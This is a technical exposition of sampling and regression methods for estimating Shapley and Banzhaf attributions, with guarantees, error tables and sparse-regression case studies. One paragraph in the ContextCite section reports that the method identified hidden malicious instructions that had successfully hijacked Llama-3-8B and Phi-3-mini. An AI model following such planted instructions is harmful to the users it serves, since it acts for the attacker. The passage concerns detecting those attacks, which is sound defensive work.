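Besides pairing masks, the user can choose how often to draw each mask size. KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to the Shapley kernel, but Musco and Witter point out that this choice is a heuristic. The kernel determines each mask's weight in the full regression, which is not quite the same as how much evaluating that mask improves the estimate. Their method, Leverage SHAP, draws masks by leverage score instead. They prove a guarantee on its accuracy, and in their tests it had about half the error of the SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP.

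### What a leverage score measures

The leverage score of a row in a regression describes how much that row can influence the fit. If x_j is the j-th row of the design matrix X, its score is

$$\ell_j = x_j\,(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j^\top .$$

When the measured output for row j rises by 1, the fitted value for that row rises by ℓ_j. Every score lies between 0 and 1, and if X has full rank the scores add up to the number of coefficients.

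Consider a straight line with an intercept, fitted to four points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 9. The mean of x is 3 and the squared distances from it add up to 50, so the formula reduces to 1/4 + (x − 3)²/50. The scores are 0.43, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.97, which add up to 2. The line has to pass close to the value measured at x = 9 because no other point lies nearby. Someone who could take only two of the four measurements should include that one.

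Leverage score sampling draws each row with probability proportional to its leverage score. The fit then divides each sampled row's squared error by that probability, so the sampled objective is correct on average.

### Scores for the Shapley regression

The Shapley regression has 2^d − 2 rows, far too many to compute their leverage scores one by one, but Musco and Witter found a formula that makes this unnecessary.

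Leverage scores apply to regressions without constraints, so they start by removing the constraint that the coefficients add up to v(**1**) − v(**0**). They give every unit an equal share of that total and fit only the deviations from it, which must add up to zero. The matrix P = I − **11**ᵀ/d enforces this by subtracting the mean from any vector it multiplies. Let Z be the matrix with rows √w(s) zᵀ, where s is the number of units in the mask z and

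$$w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom ds s(d-s)}$$

is the Shapley kernel without its constant. The problem becomes ordinary least squares with design matrix A = ZP and an output vector b, adjusted for the equal shares.

All units play the same role in Z, so ZᵀZ has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. The two values differ by exactly 1/d, which means that ZᵀZ = I/d + c**11**ᵀ for some constant c. Multiplying by P on both sides removes the second part and leaves

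$$A^\top A = \tfrac1d P .$$

All d − 1 non-zero singular values of A therefore equal 1/√d, so the full regression determines every contrast between units equally well.

The (pseudo-)inverse of AᵀA is dP, and the row of A for a mask of size s is √w(s)(z − (s/d)**1**)ᵀ. The squared length of the vector in brackets is s(d − s)/d. The leverage score is therefore

$$\ell_z = d\,w(s)\,\frac{s(d-s)}{d} = \frac{1}{\binom ds}.$$

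The leverage scores of the C(d, s) masks of size s add up to 1 for every s. So to sample by leverage, the user draws a size uniformly from 1 to d − 1 and then a random subset of that size. The fit weights each mask in proportion to 1/(s(d − s)).

The table shows how often each size comes up for d = 10. Sizes 6 to 9 come up as often as sizes 4 to 1, respectively. Later work introduced the geometric mean of the first two distributions as a compromise. Coin tosses are the natural choice for Banzhaf values.

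| Units kept | KernelSHAP | Leverage scores | Geometric mean | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6% | 11.1% | 15.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 11.1% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 9.2% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 24.6% |

The difference grows with d. For 100 units, about 20% of KernelSHAP's draws are masks that keep or remove a single unit, compared with 2% for leverage sampling.

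### The guarantee

Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, Leverage SHAP returns estimates φ̂ that satisfy

$$\|A\hat\phi-b\|^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\|A\phi-b\|^2$$

after an expected number of evaluations of order

$$d\log\frac d\eta + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\,\eta}.$$

For a fixed failure probability, this is d log d + d/ε. The first term is the number of masks needed for the sampled matrix to preserve the length of every vector Ax to within a constant factor. Otherwise, the sample could carry almost no information about some contrast between units. The second term limits how much the residual affects the estimated coefficients. With d = 50, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the two terms are about 350 and 10,000, before constants. The second is so large partly because the proof uses Markov's inequality, which requires 20 times as many evaluations to turn a bound on the average error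 into one that holds with 95% probability.

The theorem bounds the regression objective, meaning the weighted squared error of the linear fit over all masks. Users care about the Shapley values themselves. Because all the non-zero singular values of A are equal, the two are closely related:

$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 = d\,\big(\|A\hat\phi-b\|^2-\|A\phi-b\|^2\big).$$

The squared error of the estimates is thus at most εd times the misfit ‖Aφ − b‖², the value of the objective at the exact Shapley values. The misfit is zero when v is additive, so the estimates are exact. Strong interactions in v make the misfit large, and a fit whose objective is within 10% of the minimum can then still have inaccurate coefficients.

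Musco and Witter express this through the misfit ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|A\phi-b\|^2}{\|A\phi\|^2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \varepsilon\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 .$$

On the four smallest data sets, the median γ over 100 predictions was between 0.14 and 0.40, and the third quartile was below 1. On value functions constructed to have chosen values of γ, the error of every regression method tested rose with γ, so the ratio seems to measure difficulty and not just be a by-product of the proof.

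The matrix A removes the average of the coefficients, so Aφ is zero whenever all units have the same Shapley value, as in the bicycle classifier. The ratio γ is then undefined, but the bound in terms of the misfit itself still applies.

Musco and Witter show that no method can guarantee that every estimate is within, say, a factor of two of its true value without an impractical number of evaluations. Suppose v is 0 for every mask except possibly one. If there is such an exception, the Shapley values of its members are non-zero. Otherwise, all the Shapley values are zero. Telling the two cases apart requires finding the exceptional mask, which may take about 2^d evaluations.

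### Lower bounds and guarantees for other methods

The linear dependence on d is unavoidable for a guarantee of this kind. *Kernel Banzhaf* shows this for the corresponding regression by considering an additive v. The best objective is then zero, so a fit whose objective is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best must be exact, which takes at least d linearly independent masks.

Musco and Witter cite a 2019 result by Chen and Price that regression in general needs on the order of d/ε outputs in the worst case, if nothing is assumed about the residual. Leverage sampling is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. More complicated sampling schemes remove the logarithm, but it isn't clear how to run them efficiently on a matrix with 2^d rows. The lower bound does not apply to methods that assume something about v, such as that few units matter.

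KernelSHAP now has guarantees at finite n too. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) provides them and covers both methods. Musco and Witter acknowledge this in their revised paper.

The large-sample variance formula for a regression estimate omits a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n but may be large when d is large. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that this remainder is negligible once n is of order d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP, or d log² d for Leverage SHAP. The proof assumes that the output is bounded and that the total variance of the d estimates is of order d/n. For d = 100, the two expressions are about 45,000 and 2,100, ignoring constant factors.

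These sample sizes are enough for the formula to be accurate, but they don't imply that KernelSHAP needs 20 times as many masks to reach a given error. The gap comes from the largest possible influence of a single draw, which is its leverage score divided by its sampling probability. With 100 units, this ratio is 99 for every mask under leverage sampling. Under KernelSHAP, it reaches 259 for masks that keep half the units, because these masks are rarely drawn and must have a large influence when they are.

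### How the noise depends on mask size

The variance formula also shows when leverage sampling is the better choice. (The calculations in this subsection are the author's own, based on the large-sample formula for independent masks.) Let Q(s) be the probability of drawing size s, and let g(s) be the average squared gap between v and the linear prediction over masks of that size. The variances of the d Shapley estimates then add up to approximately

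$$\frac dn\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{g(s)}{s(d-s)\,Q(s)} .$$

For leverage sampling, this is d(d − 1)/n times the misfit. The objective therefore exceeds its minimum by a fraction of about (d − 1)/n on average. With 50 units, 490 masks give an average ε of 0.1, compared with the 10,000 or more masks in the theorem.

The sum is smallest when Q(s) is proportional to the square root of g(s)/(s(d − s)), so the best distribution depends on which mask sizes the linear model fits badly. If v has a single two-way interaction, g(s) is proportional to s(d − s), and it is best to draw all sizes equally often, as leverage sampling does. In that case, KernelSHAP needs 1.15 times as many masks as leverage sampling for 10 units and 1.76 times as many for 100.

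If instead the gap is equally large at every size, KernelSHAP and leverage sampling have the same variance. The geometric mean of their two distributions is then optimal, and for 100 units its variance is 21% lower. KernelSHAP's distribution is the best of the three only if the gap is largest for nearly empty and nearly full masks. This seems unlikely for most models, because the constraints force the gap to zero at the empty and full masks.

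One could also estimate g(s) from the data. Liu and colleagues do something similar with EASE. It uses part of the evaluation budget on a pilot sample, chooses both the distribution of sizes and an approximation to v based on the results, and then draws new masks for the estimate. They report lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

### Measured errors

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight data sets. The models were boosted trees, so TreeSHAP could compute the exact Shapley values. The table gives the mean relative squared error in thousandths, over 100 runs with n = 10d. It leaves out the iris data, whose four units have only 16 masks. "Redraws" means the same mask can be drawn more than once.

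| Data set | Units | KernelSHAP, unpaired | SHAP library | KernelSHAP, paired, redraws | Leverage, paired, redraws | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 30.0 | 3.01 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 59.2 | 7.91 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 2.27 |
| Census income | 12 | 59.6 | 10.4 | 6.35 | 4.74 | 4.16 |
| Artificial, correlated | 60 | 47.1 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 6.35 | 6.62 |
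| Artificial, independent | 60 | 26.9 | 5.07 | 4.25 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| NHANES | 79 | 54.2 | 7.13 | 7.72 | 4.65 | 5.05 |
| Communities and crime | 101 | 118 | 23.1 | 25.7 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

The largest error in the last column, 13.9 thousandths, means that the error vector is typically about 12% as long as the vector of true Shapley values.

Leverage SHAP had on average 50% of the SHAP library's error over budgets from 5d to 160d, excluding cases where the budget covered every mask. The ratio averaged 25% on data sets with at most 12 units and 65% on those with 60 or more. At 65%, the library would need about one and a half times as many evaluations to match Leverage SHAP.

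Most of Leverage SHAP's improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from pairing. Removing pairing multiplied the error by about 5 to 7 on the larger data sets and by 10 to 50 on the smaller ones. Sampling without replacement made hardly any difference with 60 or more units. With 12 or fewer units, it reduced the error by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4 at n = 10d, and by more as the budget approached 2^d.

The methods in the two "redraws" columns differ only in their size distribution, so comparing them isolates its effect. Leverage sampling reduced the error by 4% to 25% on the small data sets and by 38% to 47% on the large ones. Without pairing, the reductions on the four large data sets were 35%, 40%, 39% and 43%, in the order of the table. The formula for a single two-way interaction predicts 38%, 38%, 41% and 43%. These models have far more complicated interactions, so the close agreement may be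 partly luck.

Musco and Witter also added random noise to every output. Leverage SHAP kept its lead at low and moderate noise levels, but at the highest levels the SHAP library was close and sometimes slightly ahead. This fits the variance formula. Evaluation noise adds the same amount to g(s) at every size, so two distributions that perform equally well when the gap is constant should become hard to tell apart once the noise dominates.

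The trees in these tests had a maximum depth of four, which rules out interactions among more than four features. Results for neural networks could be quite different. The code Musco and Witter released fixes the number of masks of each size in advance, whereas the proof draws it at random. They expect the guarantee to hold for this version too, but haven't proved it.

### Repeated masks and their weights

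The SHAP library's version already uses pairing and avoids most repeats, yet plain paired KernelSHAP beat it on five of the seven data sets in the table. Olsen and Jullum (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*. They found that the library's code (version 0.46.0) does not pair masks that keep exactly half the units, which exist only when d is even. The library lost on all five data sets with an even number of units and won on the two with an odd number, 79 and 101. Its loss was greatest for eight units, where these masks make up the largest share of the sample. Part of Leverage SHAP's advantage on small data sets therefore probably comes from this omission rather than from leverage scores.

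Olsen and Jullum mainly address how to handle masks that are drawn more than once. A deterministic model gives the same output each time, so KernelSHAP software typically evaluates the mask once and weights it by the number of draws. Because the draws are random, one mask of size 1 may come up four times and another only once. The first then gets four times the weight, even though both were equally likely to be drawn.

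Using the Shapley kernel as the weight would remove the luck but introduce a bias, because it ignores that rare masks are in the sample only if they happened to come up. Olsen and Jullum instead use the expected number of draws, given that the mask came up at least once. If p is the probability of drawing the mask and L is the number of draws, the weight is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^L}.$$

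For ten units and 100 draws, a mask of size 1 has p = 0.0196 and, if it appears at all, is expected to appear 2.3 times. A mask of size 5 has p = 0.00028 and a corresponding expected count of 1.01. The correct ratio of their weights is therefore about 2.2, whereas the Shapley kernel gives 70. With paired masks, p in the denominator becomes 2p and L becomes L/2.

The SHAP library reduces repeats in another way. It includes every mask of a given size, along with the complements, if the budget is large enough that a random sample would be expected to cover them. With ten units and a budget of 100, it evaluates all 20 masks that keep or remove one unit and draws the other 80 at random. It would need a budget of 268 to include all masks of sizes 2 and 8 as well.

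Leverage SHAP includes each complementary pair independently, with a probability proportional to its leverage score and capped at 1. With eight units and 80 evaluations, it includes all 16 masks of sizes 1 and 7 and about 12 of each other size. The fit divides each mask's weight by its probability of inclusion, so it needs no correction for repeats.

Olsen and Jullum combined their weights with consistent pairing and the library's rule for including all masks of a given size. In tests on tabular data, this combination needed 5% to 50% fewer evaluations than the library for the same accuracy. *shapr*, which implements the new weights, describes the result as needing only 5% to 50% of the evaluations, which is a much stronger claim. The saving should be small when d is large and n is a modest multiple of d, because few masks are then drawn more than once.

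The argument for ignoring how many times a mask was drawn also depends on the model being deterministic. If each draw gives a new noisy measurement, the average of four measurements of a mask is more accurate than a single measurement, so it makes sense to give a mask drawn four times more weight than a mask drawn once.

### Banzhaf values

For Banzhaf values, plain coin tosses are already leverage sampling. *Kernel Banzhaf* writes each mask as a row with +½ for every unit present and −½ for every unit absent. Any two columns of the full matrix are orthogonal, so AᵀA is 2^{d−2} times the identity matrix. Every row has squared length d/4, which gives every mask the same leverage score:

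$$\ell_z = \frac{d/4}{2^{d-2}} = \frac{d}{2^d}.$$

Drawing masks uniformly, without weights, therefore gives the same kind of guarantee as Leverage SHAP. The number of evaluations is of the same order, and the guarantee again includes a misfit ratio γ.

This regression has no intercept, so the average output counts as part of the misfit. Adding 100 to every output would greatly increase γ without changing the Banzhaf values. The actual algorithm avoids this problem by pairing each mask with its complement, which cancels any constant added to the outputs. *Kernel Banzhaf* notes that pairing has almost no effect on the theoretical bound, but in practice it helps when outputs are far from zero.

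The paper compares its method, Kernel Banzhaf, with two others on eight data sets with 8 to 241 units, using n = 20d. Monte Carlo sampling estimates each unit's value from a separate set of evaluations. Maximum sample reuse takes the average output over all masks that contain a unit and subtracts the average over those that lack it. The median relative squared error was 0.002 to 0.017 for Monte Carlo sampling, 0.037 to 0.055 for maximum sample reuse, and at most 0.0012 for Kernel Banzhaf.

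The figures for maximum sample reuse are close to what theory predicts for a nearly additive model. Maximum sample reuse compares masks with and without unit 1, so the effects of all the other units act as noise. For an exactly additive v, its relative squared error is about (d − 1)/n, or just under 0.05 at n = 20d (the author's arithmetic).

### Bounds for direct averages

A regression must store a d-by-d matrix and solve a linear system. For 3,072 units, the largest case in Li and colleagues' experiments, the matrix takes up a manageable 75 megabytes or so. For 50,000 training examples, it would take up 20 gigabytes. This is the main reason to consider direct averages such as Adalina, which keep only a few running totals per unit.

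Li and colleagues prove that a direct average for Shapley values has an error vector shorter than ε with probability at least 1 − η if

$$n \ge \frac{4\,d\,K^2C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\eta, \qquad K=\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(d-s)}} .$$

Here C is the largest absolute value of the output, and ε is an absolute error, unlike in the theorem for Leverage SHAP. K is always less than π, so the bound is linear in d with no logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs bounded the error of each unit separately, and combining the results added a factor of log d. Li and colleagues avoid this factor by treating the error as a single vector. If the output is a probability, the bound for 100 units with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05 is about 1.2 million evaluations.

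To reach this bound, the sampler must draw mask sizes with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)), the geometric mean in the earlier table. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues had already proposed this distribution for unbiased KernelSHAP. Li and colleagues show that only this distribution minimises their bound. Their bounds for unbiased KernelSHAP contain an additional factor of log d when masks are drawn with KernelSHAP's distribution or leverage sampling.

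This is consistent with the good results for leverage sampling in regressions. The noise of a direct average comes from the whole output, not just from the gap g(s). In the worst case the output is equally large at every mask size, while the gap is usually smaller near the empty and full masks. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues also constructed a value function for which the geometric mean does worse than leverage sampling by a factor of √d, but its outputs grow in proportion to d, which violates the assumption that C stays constant.

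Adalina uses the geometric-mean distribution and subtracts its running estimate of the mean output. Its proven bound is about ten times weaker than the one above, although its mean squared error is usually lower. The bound is weaker because estimating the mean from the same masks makes the terms of the average depend on each other, and the proof has to allow for that.

Li and colleagues tested Adalina on boosted trees for twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 units, mostly with 1,000 evaluations per unit. It did consistently well for Banzhaf values and several other weightings, but for Shapley values unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate. They suggest that subtracting a multiple of the mask size, as unbiased KernelSHAP can do, may track the output better than subtracting a constant. They compared Adalina only with other low-memory methods, not with Leverage SHAP or the original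 KernelSHAP.

Adalina's mean subtraction achieves nothing with paired masks, because any constant already cancels within a pair. To keep the benefit of both techniques, Li and colleagues recommend running Adalina on half the difference between the outputs for a mask and its complement.

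## Sparsity: fewer masks than unknowns

The regressions described so far need at least one mask per unknown coefficient. For a document of 500 sentences, that means at least 501 runs of a language model to explain a single answer. But if only a few sentences matter, far fewer runs can be enough.

In the extreme case, v is additive and exactly one of 500 units affects it. We can number the units from 1 to 500 in nine-digit binary and use one mask for each digit position, keeping the units that have a 1 there. A mask's output differs from the empty mask's exactly when the important unit has a 1 in that position, so nine masks and the empty one identify the unit. The difference is the unit's coefficient.

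### Choosing among exact fits

With fewer masks than unknowns, infinitely many sets of coefficients can fit the measurements exactly, so the user needs a rule for choosing one. For example, with three units, the empty mask might give an output of 0, while units 1 and 2 together give 6, and so do units 1 and 3. Then β₁ + β₂ = 6 and β₁ + β₃ = 6, which leaves one coefficient free. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (4, 2, 2), while the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (6, 0, 0).

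If the true function is 6z₁, the absolute-value rule recovers it exactly. But 6z₂ + 6z₃ gives the same outputs on these masks, and if that is the true function, the rule is badly wrong. The user can't tell the two apart from the measurements, so they have to assume that the sparser one is more likely.

LASSO applies this rule while allowing for noise. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^n\Big(y_j-\beta_0-\sum_i\beta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i| ,$$

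where y_j is the output for the j-th mask and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, if an exact fit exists. A larger λ tolerates some misfit and usually sets more coefficients to zero. Computers solve this problem quickly because it is convex. Trying every possible set of ten units out of 500 would instead take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ regressions.

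### The sample bound and its premises

If only k of the d coefficients matter, sparse regression needs on the order of k log(d/k) masks. This is roughly the logarithm of the number of possible sets of k units, from which the regression has to identify the right one. For d = 500 and k = 10, k ln(d/k) is about 39, while ordinary least squares needs at least 501 masks.

The figure of 39 leaves out a constant factor. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives some idea of its size from a synthetic system with four non-zero terms among 2,080 candidates. The formula gives 25 masks for this system, but reliable recovery took 64 or 72, depending on the size of the intervention. At the same ratio, d = 500 and k = 10 would require 100 to 115 masks. This is a rough guide, since the constant depends on the masks, the noise and the accuracy required.

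The bound has three premises. At most k coefficients differ from zero, or the rest are small enough to ignore. The masks don't confuse units with one another, which means that no small group of units has almost the same pattern of presence and absence as another. And the noise is bounded, including the part of the output that comes from interactions. Textbook guarantees for this kind of regression then have the form

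$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|\le C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i\notin K}|\beta_i|+\sigma\right),$$

where K is the set of the k largest coefficients, σ is the typical size of the noise in one measurement, and C is a constant.

Small effects stay expensive even when all three premises hold. With coin-toss masks, the standard error of a coefficient is about 2σ/√n. Among 490 irrelevant units, the largest coefficient that arises by chance may be around 3.5 standard errors. To stand out from these, a real coefficient β needs at least about 50σ²/β² masks. That is 50 masks if β equals σ, but 5,000 if it is a tenth as large. (These figures, like the examples in the next two subsections that name no source, are the author's own arithmetic.)

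### Small effects, duplicates and interactions

Many small effects can add up and make the guarantee useless. Suppose ten of 500 units have a coefficient of 1 and the other 490 have a coefficient of 0.1. The sum in the guarantee is 49, which makes the bound about 15 before multiplying by the constant, but the vector of true coefficients has a length of only 3.9.

LASSO might find the ten large coefficients with 100 masks, because the small effects together act like noise with a standard deviation of 1.1. But a model built on those ten does not explain a third of the output's variance. It also predicts no change when all 490 other units are removed, although the output falls by 49. Since v is additive and noiseless in this example, ordinary least squares would recover all 500 coefficients exactly from 501 independent masks.

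LASSO can't separate two units that every mask keeps or removes together. Any split of their total effect into two coefficients of the same sign has the same penalty, so the split it returns depends on the solver. With few masks, LASSO can also partly confuse units whose patterns happen to be correlated. With 39 coin-toss masks and 500 units, each unit's pattern typically has a correlation of about 0.5 with that of some other unit. With 200 masks, this falls to about 0.23.

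The other problem is redundancy. Suppose a document states a fact twice and the model answers correctly if at least one statement remains. Removing either statement alone doesn't change the answer, but coin-toss masks remove both a quarter of the time, so each gets a coefficient of 1/2. If the document states the fact ten times, only one mask in 1,024 removes every copy. With 32 masks, the answer will most likely never change, and the fit will give all ten statements a coefficient of zero.

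Strong interactions violate the noise premise. Erramilli measured some in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences about two people that the model has to complete with the right name. Three attention heads promote the right name, and two others suppress names that earlier heads have copied. The output is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Replacing the first group's activity with its average lowered this output by 0.30, and doing the same to the suppressing heads raised it by 2.27. Adding the two effects predicts a rise of 1.97 when both groups are replaced, but the actual rise was only 0.14, because the suppressing heads have little left to suppress once the first group's activity is replaced.

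Using more masks would not have fixed this. Erramilli measured 240 masks over 13 heads, and an additive model with one coefficient per head explained 76% of the variance on held-out masks. A model based on how many heads each mask removed from each group explained 75%. Adding one product term for the two groups raised that to 89%. By contrast, pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement for refusals by Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger language model, where an additive model explained 98% of the variance after calibration.

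One can test a sparse fit without knowing whether its assumptions hold. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, note that about 1/ε² fresh masks are enough to estimate a linear model's mean squared error to within ε, however many units there are. If each squared error lies between 0 and 1, 184 masks give a margin of error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

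A large error can mean that the coefficients are wrong or that the function isn't linear. To distinguish these cases, Karchmer and colleagues use an algorithm by Saunshi and colleagues that estimates the error of the best possible linear fit without computing that fit. It takes on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations, again regardless of d. If the best possible error is also large, a better sparse regression won't help.

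### Shrinkage and changing selections

LASSO systematically underestimates the size of the coefficients it keeps. For coin-toss masks with nearly uncorrelated columns, its solution is approximately

$$\hat\beta_i^{\text{LASSO}} = \operatorname{sign}(b_i)\,\max(|b_i|-4\lambda,\,0),$$

where b_i is the ordinary least-squares coefficient. The penalty sets coefficients smaller than 4λ to zero and moves all others towards zero by 4λ.

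Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and n is 100, so the standard error is 0.2. The threshold 4λ has to be about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.7, to exclude nearly all of 490 irrelevant units. A true coefficient of 2 then comes out as 1.3 on average. More masks reduce this bias only if the user also lowers λ, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Many implementations choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and picks the value that best predicts the rest. Another option is to refit the selected units by ordinary least squares, as LIME does. This removes the shrinkage but introduces a different bias, because units near the threshold get selected when noise pushes their estimates up. In the same example, a unit with a true coefficient of 0.7 has an average refitted coefficient of about 0.86 in the runs that select it. Refitting on fresh masks would avoid this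 bias.

The selected set also changes from run to run because of the threshold. A unit with a true coefficient of 0.7 is selected about half the time. With five such units, two independent runs agree on all five only about 3% of the time, even though both reliably find the units with a coefficient of 2. Units with similar patterns make this worse, since a few different masks can move an effect from one unit to the other. Choosing λ by cross-validation adds some variation, because λ then depends on the sample too.

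### Sentences in a language model's context

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses LASSO to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to make a particular statement. Each mask deletes a random set of sentences, half of them on average. For each mask, the method records the probability p that the model would generate the same statement and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model suits this unbounded scale better than probabilities.

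The experiments used between 32 and 256 masks per statement. Whether that is fewer than the number of sentences depends on the text. The news articles averaged 32 sentences, so 32 masks is about one per sentence. Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering data set, averaged 166 sentences and had up to 872.

In one example, 32 masks were enough to explain a statement about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence article. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. This is close to the easiest case for sparse regression, since k ln(d/k) is only about 8 for k = 2 and d = 98.

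Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured sparsity on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions answered from Wikipedia. They removed each sentence on its own and counted it as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Usually only a few sentences were relevant, even in long texts. With few masks, LASSO also predicted the outputs for held-out masks better than ordinary least squares did.

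However, the relevance test misses redundancy, so a fact stated twice may yield no relevant sentences. Many sentences that each change the probability by less than a factor of two could also matter together. The held-out predictions are therefore better evidence than the counts that the sparse model works.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient norms, semantic similarity and removing one sentence at a time, and more masks improved it further. It also did well at finding malicious instructions hidden in a text, which is a sparse problem because one sentence changes the whole response. For Llama-3-8B, it ranked the malicious text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of automatically optimised ones, though with only about 20 examples of each.

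The penalty was fixed at λ = 0.01. If the masks and outputs enter the regression unscaled, this shrinks each coefficient by about 0.04, compared with the 0.69 that corresponds to doubling the odds p/(1 − p). Shrinkage is then not a serious concern, but such a light penalty also filters out little noise. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses the same regression and penalty for individual tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) instead studies how many calls are needed to approximate, for all passages at once, the effect of removing each one alone, under a stability assumption.

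### Components of a network

COAR, the component attribution method of Shah and colleagues, does not assume sparsity. It uses ordinary least squares, and its standard budgets have more masks than components. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual outputs on fresh masks that remove the same fraction of components as the fitting masks.

| Model | Components | Masks | Masks per component | Correlation |
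|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 | 0.66 |

These budgets are far larger than those for text, but each mask requires one forward pass per example. The components of the two language models are also very small, with single weight vectors for GPT-2 and blocks of ten for Phi-2.

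For the ResNet-50, even a fifth of the masks gave better predictions than removing each component on its own. That is 20,000 masks, fewer than the 22,720 components. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution there, so the result must depend on how the solver chooses among the possible fits. (The name of the solver, fast-l1, suggests a penalty on absolute values, but the published objective doesn't include one.)

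Shah and colleagues' editing experiments show that a few components can have large effects. Removing eight of the ResNet-50's 22,720 components reduced its accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with little effect on other classes. But they didn't measure how sparse the coefficients were. The other components' coefficients may not be near zero, because thousands of them could have small effects, as in the example with 490 small coefficients.

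### Sparse interactions

SPEX and *ProxySPEX* assume that few interactions matter, rather than few units. They write the value function as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set T of units:

$$v(z)=\sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}z_i}.$$

Each term changes sign whenever one unit of T enters or leaves. If v is 1 when exactly one of two units is present and 0 otherwise, the only non-zero coefficients are the constant and the one for the pair. A linear fit targets the two single-unit coefficients, which are both zero, so LASSO finds no effect for either unit no matter how many masks it gets.

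SPEX uses a sparse Fourier transform to search for the large Fourier coefficients. It needs about 20,000 evaluations for 100 units and interactions among up to five of them. ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth as many, by fitting boosted decision trees to the masks and computing the coefficients from the trees.

This works because large interactions in language models usually come with large coefficients for their subsets. In 20 examples from two tasks, over 80% of the sets obtained by dropping one unit from an important interaction were also important. For example, if v is 1 only when both of two units are present, the constant, the two single-unit terms and the pair term all have the same size. Trees find such patterns easily because they can split on one unit at a time. A function that is 1 only when exactly one of the two units is present lacks this structure and would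 be much harder for trees to learn.

The experiments compare ProxySPEX with LASSO at 2, 4, 6 and 8 times d log₂ d masks. For 256 words, that is 4,096 to 16,384 masks. Even the smallest budget gives at least about 12 masks per unit, so LASSO has many more masks than linear unknowns. Its accuracy still levels off as the budget grows, while ProxySPEX's keeps improving. On average, ProxySPEX predicted held-out outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO on each of four data sets. LASSO probably levels off because it has already estimated its coefficients well and the remaining error comes from interactions.

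*ProxySPEX* partly measured sparsity. On film reviews and image captions, about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted the outputs as well as the full set. But these were coefficients of the fitted trees, so the result doesn't directly show that the language model's own function is that sparse. The d log₂ d budget comes from a rule of thumb that assumes the number of important terms grows in proportion to d. The paper says the theory behind this rule does not strictly apply.

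### Patches of an image

Important patches in an image tend to be next to each other, and sparse regression can use this. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) divides each image into 256 patches and writes every patch's coefficient as the sum of an individual part and a part built from Haar wavelets, which describe contrasts between neighbouring blocks. The penalty applies to both parts. One wavelet coefficient can affect many patches, so a large uniform region may need only a few non-zero terms.

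For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the method uses 1,023 masks, about four per patch and more than the 512 coefficients in the two parts combined. For larger images it uses only 127, fewer than the number of patches.

Danese and colleagues assume sparsity and don't test it separately. Their masks also make the regression harder. Each mask comes from a smoothed seven-by-seven grid of random values, so neighbouring patches usually appear or disappear together. The masked images look more natural as a result, but LASSO has less information for telling neighbours apart. LASSO sets the coefficients of many patches to exactly zero, which leaves those patches unranked. To break the ties, the method adds a small multiple of a simpler estimate, the average output with a patch present minus the average with it absent.

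For large images, the method relies mostly on a different kind of sparsity. It first blurs each of 16 squares in turn. It then divides each of the squares with the largest effects into four smaller ones and repeats the process on those. If at most s squares per level need dividing and there are ℓ levels, the search takes no more than 17 + 4sℓ evaluations. Doubling the width of the image adds one level.

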